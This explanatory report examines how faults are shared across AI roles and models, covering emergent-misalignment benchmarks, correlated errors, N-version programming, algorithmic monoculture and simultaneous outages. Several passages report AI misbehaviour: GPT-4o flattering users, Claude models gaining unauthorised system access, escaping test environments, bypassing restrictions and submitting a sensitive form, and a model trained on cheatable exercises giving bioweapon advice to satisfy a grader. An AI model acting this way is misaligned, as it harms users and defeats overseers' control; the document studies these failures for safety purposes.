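Most experiments on emergent misalignment measure a model's behaviour with one number, the share of misaligned answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, flattery, discrimination and dangerous advice. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 data sets, which gave 104 fine-tuned models, and tested them on 3,202 items. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, so that writing more insecure code, for example, would not count against a model trained on it.

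For each behaviour, the benchmark reports how far its rate rose as a share of the largest possible rise:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model gave deceptive answers to 60% of items before fine-tuning and 77% afterwards, the shift would be 0.17/0.40, or 0.425. A shift of 0 means the rate didn't change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time.

| Model | Average of all eight behaviours | Deception | Flattery | Dangerous advice |
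|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B have similar averages, but only Qwen3-8B became noticeably more flattering. Most of Gemma-4-31B's change was in deception, while Ministral-3-14B got much worse on seven of the eight behaviours.

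Domingues and colleagues also put the original eight questions to the same models. They found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions. In 68% of these pairs, the shifts for at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. The eight models trained on insecure code, the data that made the effect famous, averaged 0.00 on the original questions, although discrimination shifted by 0.18. A developer who relied on those questions, the usual test, would have concluded that the training had done no damage.

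The benchmark has its own weaknesses. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs. Ministral-3-14B also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misbehaviour may be incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B's near-perfect score may reflect its unusual design, since the fine-tuning method left parts of most layers untouched. The eight behaviours are kinds of fault rather than roles, so the results don't show whether a model that became more deceptive did so equally in medicine, law and customer service.

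Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) make a more basic criticism in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. They fine-tuned models on non-malicious data, such as unusual aesthetic preferences and toilet humour, then asked them the original eight questions. Of the coherent answers, 5.88% counted as misaligned after the aesthetic data and 4.52% after the toilet humour. Others have reported rates below 10% for openly harmful data, so some of what looks like learned malice may be a side effect of any odd training. The misaligned answers could reflect weaker safeguards, lost ability or a change of persona, and the experiment can't distinguish between these.

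This criticism weakens the claim that models turn "evil", but it adds to the worry about shared faults, because it means that even harmless training data can cause trouble in unrelated tasks.

The evidence is contradictory on whether more capable models are more susceptible. Betley and colleagues found the effect almost absent in weaker models and strongest in GPT-4.1, which would support Yampolskiy's forecast that failures get worse as systems improve. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also reports that larger models are more susceptible. But Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, and the two most recently released of their eight models were the least affected.

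*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) provides one sign that susceptibility to misalignment depends on the model rather than the subject of the fine-tuning. It used a test of whether models repeated common falsehoods. By that measure, of 12 models that received both coding and medical fine-tuning, six became misaligned after both, four after neither, and two after only one. With so few models, chance alone would produce an association this strong about 7% of the time.

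### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Companies have also found shared faults in models in public use. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. People used ChatGPT for many purposes, including very personal advice, so the same tendency could do harm in otherwise unrelated conversations.

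OpenAI attributed the flattery to a combination of changes in the update rather than a single mistake. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

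None of OpenAI's pre-release tests of the update specifically measured flattery. The standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but managers gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update.

The user trial was a poor safeguard against this fault. Users' approval had helped cause the flattery, and the trial also relied on users' approval, so a more flattering model would tend to do better in it. Testing each kind of task separately would not have helped if every test had relied on users' approval too.

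The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had changed the standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, and one reversal corrected the fault for all users. OpenAI has since treated behavioural faults as a possible reason to block a release, and it said it would add tests for flattery.

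OpenAI did not publish figures on how often the flattery appeared in each kind of conversation, so it is unclear whether the update made GPT-4o as uncritical of people's code as of their personal decisions.

### A habit that spread from one personality

A less serious case has better data. From late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the release of GPT-5.1 in November, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

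OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which made goblins about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it. During training, a reward signal meant to encourage a playful style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI checked, the signal favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same problem.

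Developers applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks later training helped spread the habit, because it used some of the model's own answers as examples. Those answers already mentioned goblins, so training on them reinforced the habit.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add a standing instruction against mentioning them in Codex, a coding tool.

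The habit of writing "goblin" was harmless, but a harmful habit could spread in the same way, from a reward for one little-used feature into other tasks and then into the next model. A habit such as recklessness would probably be harder to trace, because researchers couldn't find it by counting a particular word.

The case also shows how a fault can spread unevenly. If the habit rises by the same proportion inside and outside Nerdy, it is still far rarer outside, because it started from a much lower level there. If a reckless habit appeared in 8% of one role's tasks and 0.1% of another's, the model would have the same fault in both roles, but it might be safe enough to keep using in the second.

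### Recklessness in Anthropic's models

In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to poor security, since a test environment that should have been sealed was connected to the internet. It also identifies two faults in the models' dispositions: recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task, and motivated reasoning. The models had been told that their surroundings were simulated, and they may have explained away evidence to the contrary.

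Anthropic suspects that flawed training exercises contributed. A model that earns high scores by exploiting loopholes in exercises may learn to pursue high scores in general. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 real exercises, all chosen because they allowed cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other simulated systems and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. The experiment shows that this kind of fault can appear in unrelated tasks. It can't show how much a few flawed exercises matter in a normal training run, because every exercise in the experiment had a loophole.

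Anthropic also described a milder case from normal training. In February, a model called Mythos Preview began leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code and replies. Some training exercises had mentioned a reviewer, but the notes also appeared in tasks that did not mention one. The company discarded three days of training and changed the exercises.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. It worked around access restrictions, exploited a basic software flaw and submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. The websites belonged to unrelated organisations, including US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the earlier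 incidents.

These cases look like the same disposition in different settings, because in most of them Claude tried to get around an obstacle when it should have stopped. But similar behaviour can have separate causes. A model might submit a form because it thinks the website is part of a test, and bypass a fee because it doesn't recognise the fee as a rule. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company did not publish the number of incidents, the number of records searched or the share of runs affected. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate or tell whether the behaviour was more common in some tasks than in others.

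### Reasons to expect limited spread

Many errors affect only the task in which they arise. A model that misreads one hospital's abbreviations will still write good software, and better training on abbreviations would fix the problem without changing anything else. Even faults of disposition spread unevenly. Zhang and colleagues found that after one harmful fine-tuning, average harmlessness scores for different questions ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100, so the training had hardly affected the answers to some questions.

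The laboratory effect also depends on unusual training. Betley and colleagues describe work in which emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure. Few companies would train a model on data that bad by accident. In the same work, a little further training on good examples greatly reduced the misalignment, even when those examples came from another subject. Domingues and colleagues found almost no change in models trained on the same questions with good answers, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning usually does not cause emergent misalignment.

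However, the 75% threshold comes from one type of data and may not apply to others. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers that people had written about chemistry on a public forum. Both the most popular and the least popular answers caused some misalignment, though the unpopular ones caused more. During a review in spring 2026, Anthropic found problems in over 10% of its training exercises, ranging from loopholes to tasks that didn't work. That is far below 75%, but the company believes that flawed exercises may have contributed to its incidents.

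A shared disposition also needn't make every role fail at once. Suppose a model has ten roles, each with 1,000 tasks a day, and a bad update raises the failure rate in all of them from 0.1% to 1%. Each role would go from about one failure a day to about ten. That is a serious problem, but 99% of tasks would still succeed, and checks by people or other software could catch many of the failures. It is much less dangerous than the shared fault in the earlier calculation, which disabled all ten roles. The danger is greater when the fault also affects the checks, as it could if the hospital used its model to review the model's own work.

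### How to measure whether roles fail together

None of these experiments measured how strongly failures in one role correlate with failures in another. To measure this, researchers could choose ten real roles, such as triage, code review and customer service, and write a large set of test tasks for each. They would test every version of one model on all the tasks and record the failure rate for each role and each kind of fault. The important result would be whether failure rates in different roles change together from one version to the next, for example whether an update that makes the model more flattering to patients also makes it more flattering to programmers.

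Suppose the failure rate in each of ten roles changes from one update to the next with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the average correlation between these changes is ρ, the change in the average failure rate across all ten roles has a standard deviation of √((1 + 9ρ)/10) percentage points.

| Correlation between roles | Typical change in the average of ten roles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 points |
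| 0.1 | 0.44 points |
| 0.5 | 0.74 points |
| 1 | 1.00 point |

If an update's effects on different roles are uncorrelated, the roles that get better mostly offset those that get worse. Spreading work over ten roles gives no protection when the correlation is 1, because a bad update is then equally bad in every role.

The test would need many updates. With 12, the correlation between any two roles would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With 30, it would have to exceed about 0.36. Researchers could get more variation by deliberately fine-tuning copies of a model, as Domingues and colleagues did. Their test items are already labelled by subject area, with 15 areas in all, but the benchmark uses these labels only to remove items that are too close to the training data. Reporting each behaviour by subject would be an easy first step.

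Tests like this can also produce false correlations. Ali found that, across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters in multiple-choice questions, and that this pattern depended on a single model. Such a preference could make a model fail test questions in both medicine and law without causing failures in real work, where options aren't labeled A to D. Graders can also be unreliable. When Li and colleagues compared their automated grader with human ratings of 200 answers, the correlation was only about 0.6.

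Researchers would also have to distinguish faults of disposition, such as recklessness, from a general loss of ability. A model that has become worse at everything will fail more often in every role, even if it is no more reckless than before. For a hospital, both are faults shared across roles, but they need different remedies. Developers are best placed to run such a test because they have the old versions and the records of how each one was trained.

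## Do different AI systems make the same mistakes?

A hospital that doesn't want to depend on one general model could buy a second from another company, and have each model check the other's work or take over when the other fails. That would protect it from some faults. The update that made GPT-4o flatter users, for example, did not change any other company's model. But if both models give the same wrong dose for a drug, the second doesn't protect against that error. How much a second model helps depends on how often the two make the same mistakes.

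### Two models often choose the same wrong answer

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. To find out whether they share mistakes, researchers look only at questions both got wrong. If a question has four options, two models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using data from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average across 349 models was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

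Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, but only by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Most of the agreement therefore remained when the models came from different companies. More accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for company and design.

But one-third is too low a benchmark, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Suppose one wrong option attracts 70% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each. Two models with nothing in common would then agree 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or about 54%, of the time when both were wrong. So the 60% figure doesn't prove that the models learned the same errors from the same data. Whatever the reason, a second model that gives the same wrong answer doesn't help the hospital catch the first one's mistake.

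What matters more to the hospital is how often both models are wrong at once. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate this for two models judging whether false claims are true. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. In tests of 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. With those values and equal error rates, the formula gives these chances that both models are wrong:

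| Error rate of each model | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.26 | Correlation of 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.27% | 0.37% |

In the last row, a checker with independent errors would miss one in a hundred of the first model's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.36, it would miss more than one in three. If the correlation stays the same while models improve, an engineer who assumes independence will underestimate the checker's miss rate by a growing factor.

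The table also shows why accuracy can matter more than variety. If two models of the same family each have an error rate of 10%, replacing one with a model from another family reduces joint errors from 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving both error rates reduces them to 2.0%. In the experiments, the benefit of mixing families was proportionally smaller. Two models of the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for models of different families. With a second type of classifier, models of the same family did better, both accepting 8.4% compared with 8.9% for models of different families.

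### Are better models more alike?

Most of the models that Kim and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to newer ones. The best evidence that newer models still share mistakes comes from a test on Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, 87% of the models that got a given question wrong chose the same wrong option.

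That figure may not be comparable with the 60% on Helm. If eight of ten failing models choose option B and the other two choose C and D, 80% have made the same choice, but only 62% of pairs agree. Some questions were also unfair. Several of the hardest referred to a document that the models had not received, and one had a mistake in its answer options.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller test, which compared GPT-4.1 with models from Anthropic's Claude family on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. All four models got six of the questions wrong. With so few questions, not every comparison was statistically significant.

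It is less clear that errors become more alike as models improve. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. But Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found the opposite for programming in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They had 12 models write solutions to 224 competition problems and recorded which tests each solution failed. Solutions from different models failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance, but the stronger models' failures were more distinctive than the weaker models'.

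Errors in the answer key could explain part of this contradiction. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of the questions. Those questions can account for only about 4% of the recorded errors of a model that scores 50%, but up to 40% of the errors of a model that scores 95%. Two excellent models would both give the true answer to such a question, and their matching answers would count as a shared mistake. Excellent models also miss few easy questions, so most of their remaining errors are on questions with a tempting wrong answer.

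Weak programmers, by contrast, may resemble each other because they make the same simple errors. On one competition problem, 254 solutions were too slow to finish the larger tests. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none. But Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, so they can't show whether the trend continues among the best systems. Newer models clearly still share mistakes, but it is an open question whether they share more than older models did.

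### An experiment from 1986, repeated with AI agents

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, an idea from 1978, several teams each write a program independently from the same specification. The system runs all the programs and uses the majority answer. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million. The flap control system of the Airbus A310 used a related method, running two programs and disconnecting if their outputs differed.

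In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Each program was correct on more than 99% of those tests, but two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of them, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

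Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of making inaccurate statements. The original paper had claimed that N-version systems might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that they were useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used the same specification and had 23 models, run through five coding-agent systems, each write a program in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests and went on to the million-test trial. The expected figure for 1986 in the table comes from a Shape of Code blog post, *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

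| | 1986, students | 2026, AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main trial | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests that two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

The AI agents' programs failed less often on average than the 1986 students' programs, but Shape of Code points out that human programmers in later experiments also had much lower error rates than those students.

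The ratio of observed to expected joint failures fell from about ten for students to less than four for AI agents, but much of the change is due to one poor program. The lower ratio is therefore weak evidence that the agents are more independent. The poor program failed 10,469 tests, far more than any other, so other programs' failures would often have coincided with its own even if they were independent. Without it, only about 30 joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently, but at least 419 would remain, a ratio of about 14.

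Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions the program has to check depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains the points. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger when the points lie nearly in a line. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models. In 87 of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, both programs failed exactly the same tests.

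Four of the 1986 students also made the same geometry mistake. They compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. The researchers had told the students not to discuss the project, and the shared mistakes the researchers examined early on all involved programs from both universities.

Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are so hard that half of all programs get them wrong, and every program handles the rest correctly. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs, but they both fail on 0.25%, 100 times as often. Having different companies build the programs would remove this overlap only if different inputs were hard for each company's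 program.

### When a majority vote helps

A vote corrects a mistake only if most of the voters avoid it. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 programs and let each group decide by majority. The mean number of failures in a million tests fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three.

The very poor program inflates this improvement. The other 47 programs averaged only about 173 failures, so most users would have gained much less from voting. Voting still protects users from a bad program when nobody knows in advance which one is bad.

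Voting helped much less with the shared mistake. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419, so they were probably nearly all failing on the same inputs. Eighteen programs had between 100 and 1,000 failures. If all 18 shared one mistake, a random program would have a 37.5% chance of containing it, and a random group of three would have a 31% chance of including at least two such programs. That is close to the 31.5% of groups that failed at least once in the experiment. If more than half of the programs had shared the mistake, voting would have made it more common. In the beta-factor model's terms, voting removes most of the independent failures but leaves the common-cause ones.

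The competition problems gave a less favourable result. Nogueira and colleagues counted a solution as reliable only if it passed every test. On average, 88% of single solutions did so, rising to 90% for votes among three and 91% for votes among five. They then compared each gain with the gain that independent failures would have allowed:

effectiveness = actual gain from voting / gain expected if failures were independent

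Using different models helped: the result was 0.43 for three solutions and 0.44 for five, compared with 0.27 and 0.24 when all the solutions came from one model. Changing the programming language helped less, and changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference. But no combination did better than the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was right 98% of the time on its own, compared with 97% for the best pairing.

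These figures may overstate how much the models have in common, because the calculation treats every test as equally difficult. The researchers partly corrected for this by analysing unusual inputs separately, and solutions failed together on those even more often. They also read about 650 faulty solutions by hand. In one problem, 34 solutions had 16 different patterns of failure, but most came from the same flawed approach. Programs that seem independent in testing can therefore share a fault that has not yet made them fail in the same way.

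Majority voting was also less accurate than the best model in the test of Colombian law. The majority answer of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models get the same questions wrong.

That conclusion is too strong. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and did much better than the average model, which scored about 75%, even though it gave equal weight to models that scored as low as 57.7%. A vote among the four best models would have been a fairer test of whether shared errors cancel the benefit of voting.

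At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues also cite as a sign that the models collectively "know" the answers. But 15 people guessing at random among four options would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time, so the figure is almost no help in estimating how much useful knowledge a better method of combining answers could recover.

If a hospital can test models on a large set of realistic cases and find out which is best, it may do better to use that model than to let weaker ones vote. If it can't tell which is best, a vote protects it from choosing a particularly bad one.

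### When every employer uses the same ranking

Shared errors can also do harm when many organisations use AI for the same role. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed this problem, which they called "algorithmic monoculture", in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) summarises the 2021 result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

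In a small example, two firms each want to hire one of the same three applicants. Ana is outstanding and the other two are ordinary. Each firm's recruiters identify Ana's talent half the time, independently of the other firm's. An AI model identifies it 70% of the time, but gives both firms the same ranking. If the recruiters or the model miss her talent, they rank her last. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first.

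| Method | Chance that firm 1 hires Ana | Chance that firm 2 hires Ana | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Firm 1 uses the AI model, firm 2 its recruiters | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Both use the AI model | 35% | 35% | 70% |

Switching to the model improves firm 1's chance whether firm 2 relies on its recruiters (from 37.5% to 52.5%) or already uses the model (from 32.5% to 35%). Both firms therefore switch, and each ends up with a 35% chance, lower than the 37.5% it started with. The model is more accurate than either team of recruiters, but when it overlooks Ana, neither firm considers her.

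A shared model causes this harm only when its greater accuracy doesn't make up for the loss of a second opinion. If the model recognised Ana 80% of the time, each firm would have a 40% chance of hiring her when both used it, and both would be better off than with their own recruiters. The best outcome in the table comes when one firm uses the model and the other keeps its recruiters, but neither firm has a reason to be the one that keeps them.

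Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by having 20 language models score real résumés against real job descriptions. In one simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model for the same job, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same people. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable, so excluding them was not necessarily a mistake.

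However, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg argued in 2024 that monoculture can benefit applicants on average when firms have a fixed number of jobs to fill. About the same number of people get jobs either way, but under monoculture the successful ones receive more offers and can choose the firm they like best. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, applicants also got jobs at firms they preferred when every firm used the same model.

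A shared model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. With random rankings, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one. When all the firms used the same model, they were only about twice as likely. This would benefit people who don't have time to apply widely.

Among the arrangements that used language models, the firms did worst when they all relied on one randomly chosen model, because they were then less likely to hire the best applicants. They did best when they used the latest models from several companies. Those models made more similar errors than randomly selected models did, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

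Peng and Garg's argument depends on the number of jobs being limited. When a shared model wrongly rejects one applicant, another gets the job, so somebody gains from the mistake. In many other uses of AI, nobody gains. If three hospitals use the same model and it misses a rare disease, a patient with that disease can visit all three without getting a correct diagnosis, and no other patient becomes healthier as a result. So monoculture is probably more harmful in medicine than in hiring.

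Shared training data can cause such errors even if every organisation trains its own model. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group whose qualifications look unusual, and all the firms train on the same 1,000 records. The records have a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and every model may then reject the group's members. The firms would need about 4,600 records to reduce that chance to 1%.

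Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, only more data can fix errors of this kind. Training another model on the same records can help when the first model's error came from random choices during training, but it can't supply information the records lack.

### Do AI errors spread to human forecasters?

People could provide the independence that AI models lack, unless they also rely on AI. A crowd of forecasters can be more accurate than most of its members because their errors partly cancel out. If they all consult the same few models, their errors may stop cancelling out.

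Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested whether this has begun. He first had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of a "yes" outcome for 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. When *k* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

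*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For three models and a correlation of 0.77, this comes to about 1.2, although Spiro gives 1.3. By this measure, someone who asks all three models gains little over someone who asks one.

But the models' reasoning probably has less in common than the correlation suggests. Spiro defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If two forecasters knew nothing and said roughly 50% every time, their errors would be almost perfectly correlated, because both errors would depend mainly on what happened. So part of the 0.77 correlation may come from events that were hard to predict rather than from shared biases. Still, all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", which is a shared bias.

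Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved slightly towards the models' predictions. But both tended to move towards the truth, and after adjusting for that, he found no statistically significant sign that AI had influenced people.

This is very weak evidence that AI errors don't spread. If the true effect were as large as estimated, the test would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The later human forecasts were the first ones recorded after February 1, 2023, before any of the three models existed, so the forecasters could not have copied the models' predictions. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to AI. People with less expertise may behave differently.

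The models may also have learned their biases from people. Human forecasters before ChatGPT were too confident of a "yes" on largely the same subjects as the models. The correlation was 0.87, but it came from only five subject areas and could easily be a coincidence. If the pattern is real, a person checking an AI forecast may tend to make the same mistake as the model, even if they have never consulted AI.

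### Choosing models that fail differently

An organisation can try to find shared errors before they do harm. Gorbett and colleagues propose asking two models about both a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, which the organisation can detect without knowing the right answer. But the method misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. Models that rarely contradict themselves can therefore pass the check while sharing many mistakes.

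Another approach is to choose models whose errors overlap less. Knowing which company made a model is a poor guide to this, so Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better one in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of answers compressed together, just as a zip file is smaller when its contents repeat. After adjusting for answer length and how often each character appeared, they treated pairs that compressed less well together as more diverse.

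More diverse pairs of models chose the same wrong answer slightly less often on ten tests, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for the models' accuracy and how similar their answers were in meaning. The diversity measure is practical because an organisation can calculate it from ordinary answers before it has any examples of the models' failures.

The researchers then chose groups of five models by this measure and compared them with equally capable groups. Under majority vote, the results per 100 questions were:

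| Group of five models | Correct | Wrong | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for diversity | 72.4 | 11.4 | 16.2 |
| Equally capable comparison groups | 71.6 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

Choosing models for diversity removed about one wrong answer in ten. This estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 2.17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. Tieman and Markou think the benefit is small partly because there is little diversity, even among models from 20 providers. They suggest that similar training data, similar designs and training models on one another's answers may all have contributed to this lack of diversity.

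Part of the benefit may come from questions on which no answer wins a majority. A hospital could send those cases to a doctor, so disagreement between models would be useful even when none of them is right. Requiring four of the five models to agree would send more cases to the doctor. In the experiment, though, diverse groups answered fewer questions than the comparison groups under that stricter rule and were no more accurate on the ones they answered.

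These were exam questions with a single correct answer. Nobody has yet shown that the same method reduces shared failures among AI agents that write code, send messages and act on each other's output. One agent's mistake can also become part of the next agent's instructions, so even models with different weaknesses may repeat it.

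## How does a failure spread through shared services and connected systems?

Failures can spread in two ways. Many users can lose one service at once, as in an outage at an AI supplier. Or one system's wrong output can become another's input, as when one model enters the wrong drug in a patient's record and another writes a prescription from that record. A second AI model therefore protects a hospital only if it keeps running when the first one stops and doesn't get its information from the first.

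A wrong output is harder to detect than an outage because every system still appears to be working, so the error can spread to many of them before anyone notices.

### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow tried to explain in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why some technologies have accidents that nobody foresaw. He thought two properties mattered most. One was *interactive complexity*, which means that parts affect each other in ways that operators don't expect and can't easily see. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light made the valve appear closed, because it showed only whether the controls had sent the signal to close it. The operators then reduced the flow of emergency water to a reactor that was already losing water.

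*Tight coupling* means one event follows another so quickly that nobody has time to step in. On an electricity grid, supply has to match demand from second to second. When one power line fails, its load immediately moves to other lines, which may then overload.

Perrow argued that a system whose parts interact in unexpected ways and which leaves little slack will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its operators are. He also warned that safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds another part that can interact with the rest. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control replied that some organisations run such systems for years with very few accidents. Neither property is easy to measure, so the theory can't predict a failure rate. But it does suggest making the connections between systems easier to see and, separately, leaving enough slack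 for people to intervene.

### Three AI services failed on the same day

On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's chatbot Grok all had outages within a few hours. The times below come from the companies' status pages, as quoted in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Cornelißen's *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Service | Event |
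|---|---|---|
| 13:23 | Claude | Errors begin on several models |
| 13:26 | Claude | Anthropic starts investigating |
| 13:30 | Grok | Outages begin on the website, the mobile apps and the programming interface (API) |
| 13:41 | Claude | Anthropic identifies the cause |
| Shortly before 15:00 | ChatGPT and Codex | Errors begin |
| 15:25 | Claude | Service partly recovers |
| 16:06 | Claude | Anthropic deploys a fix |
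| 16:23 | Claude | Anthropic closes the incident |

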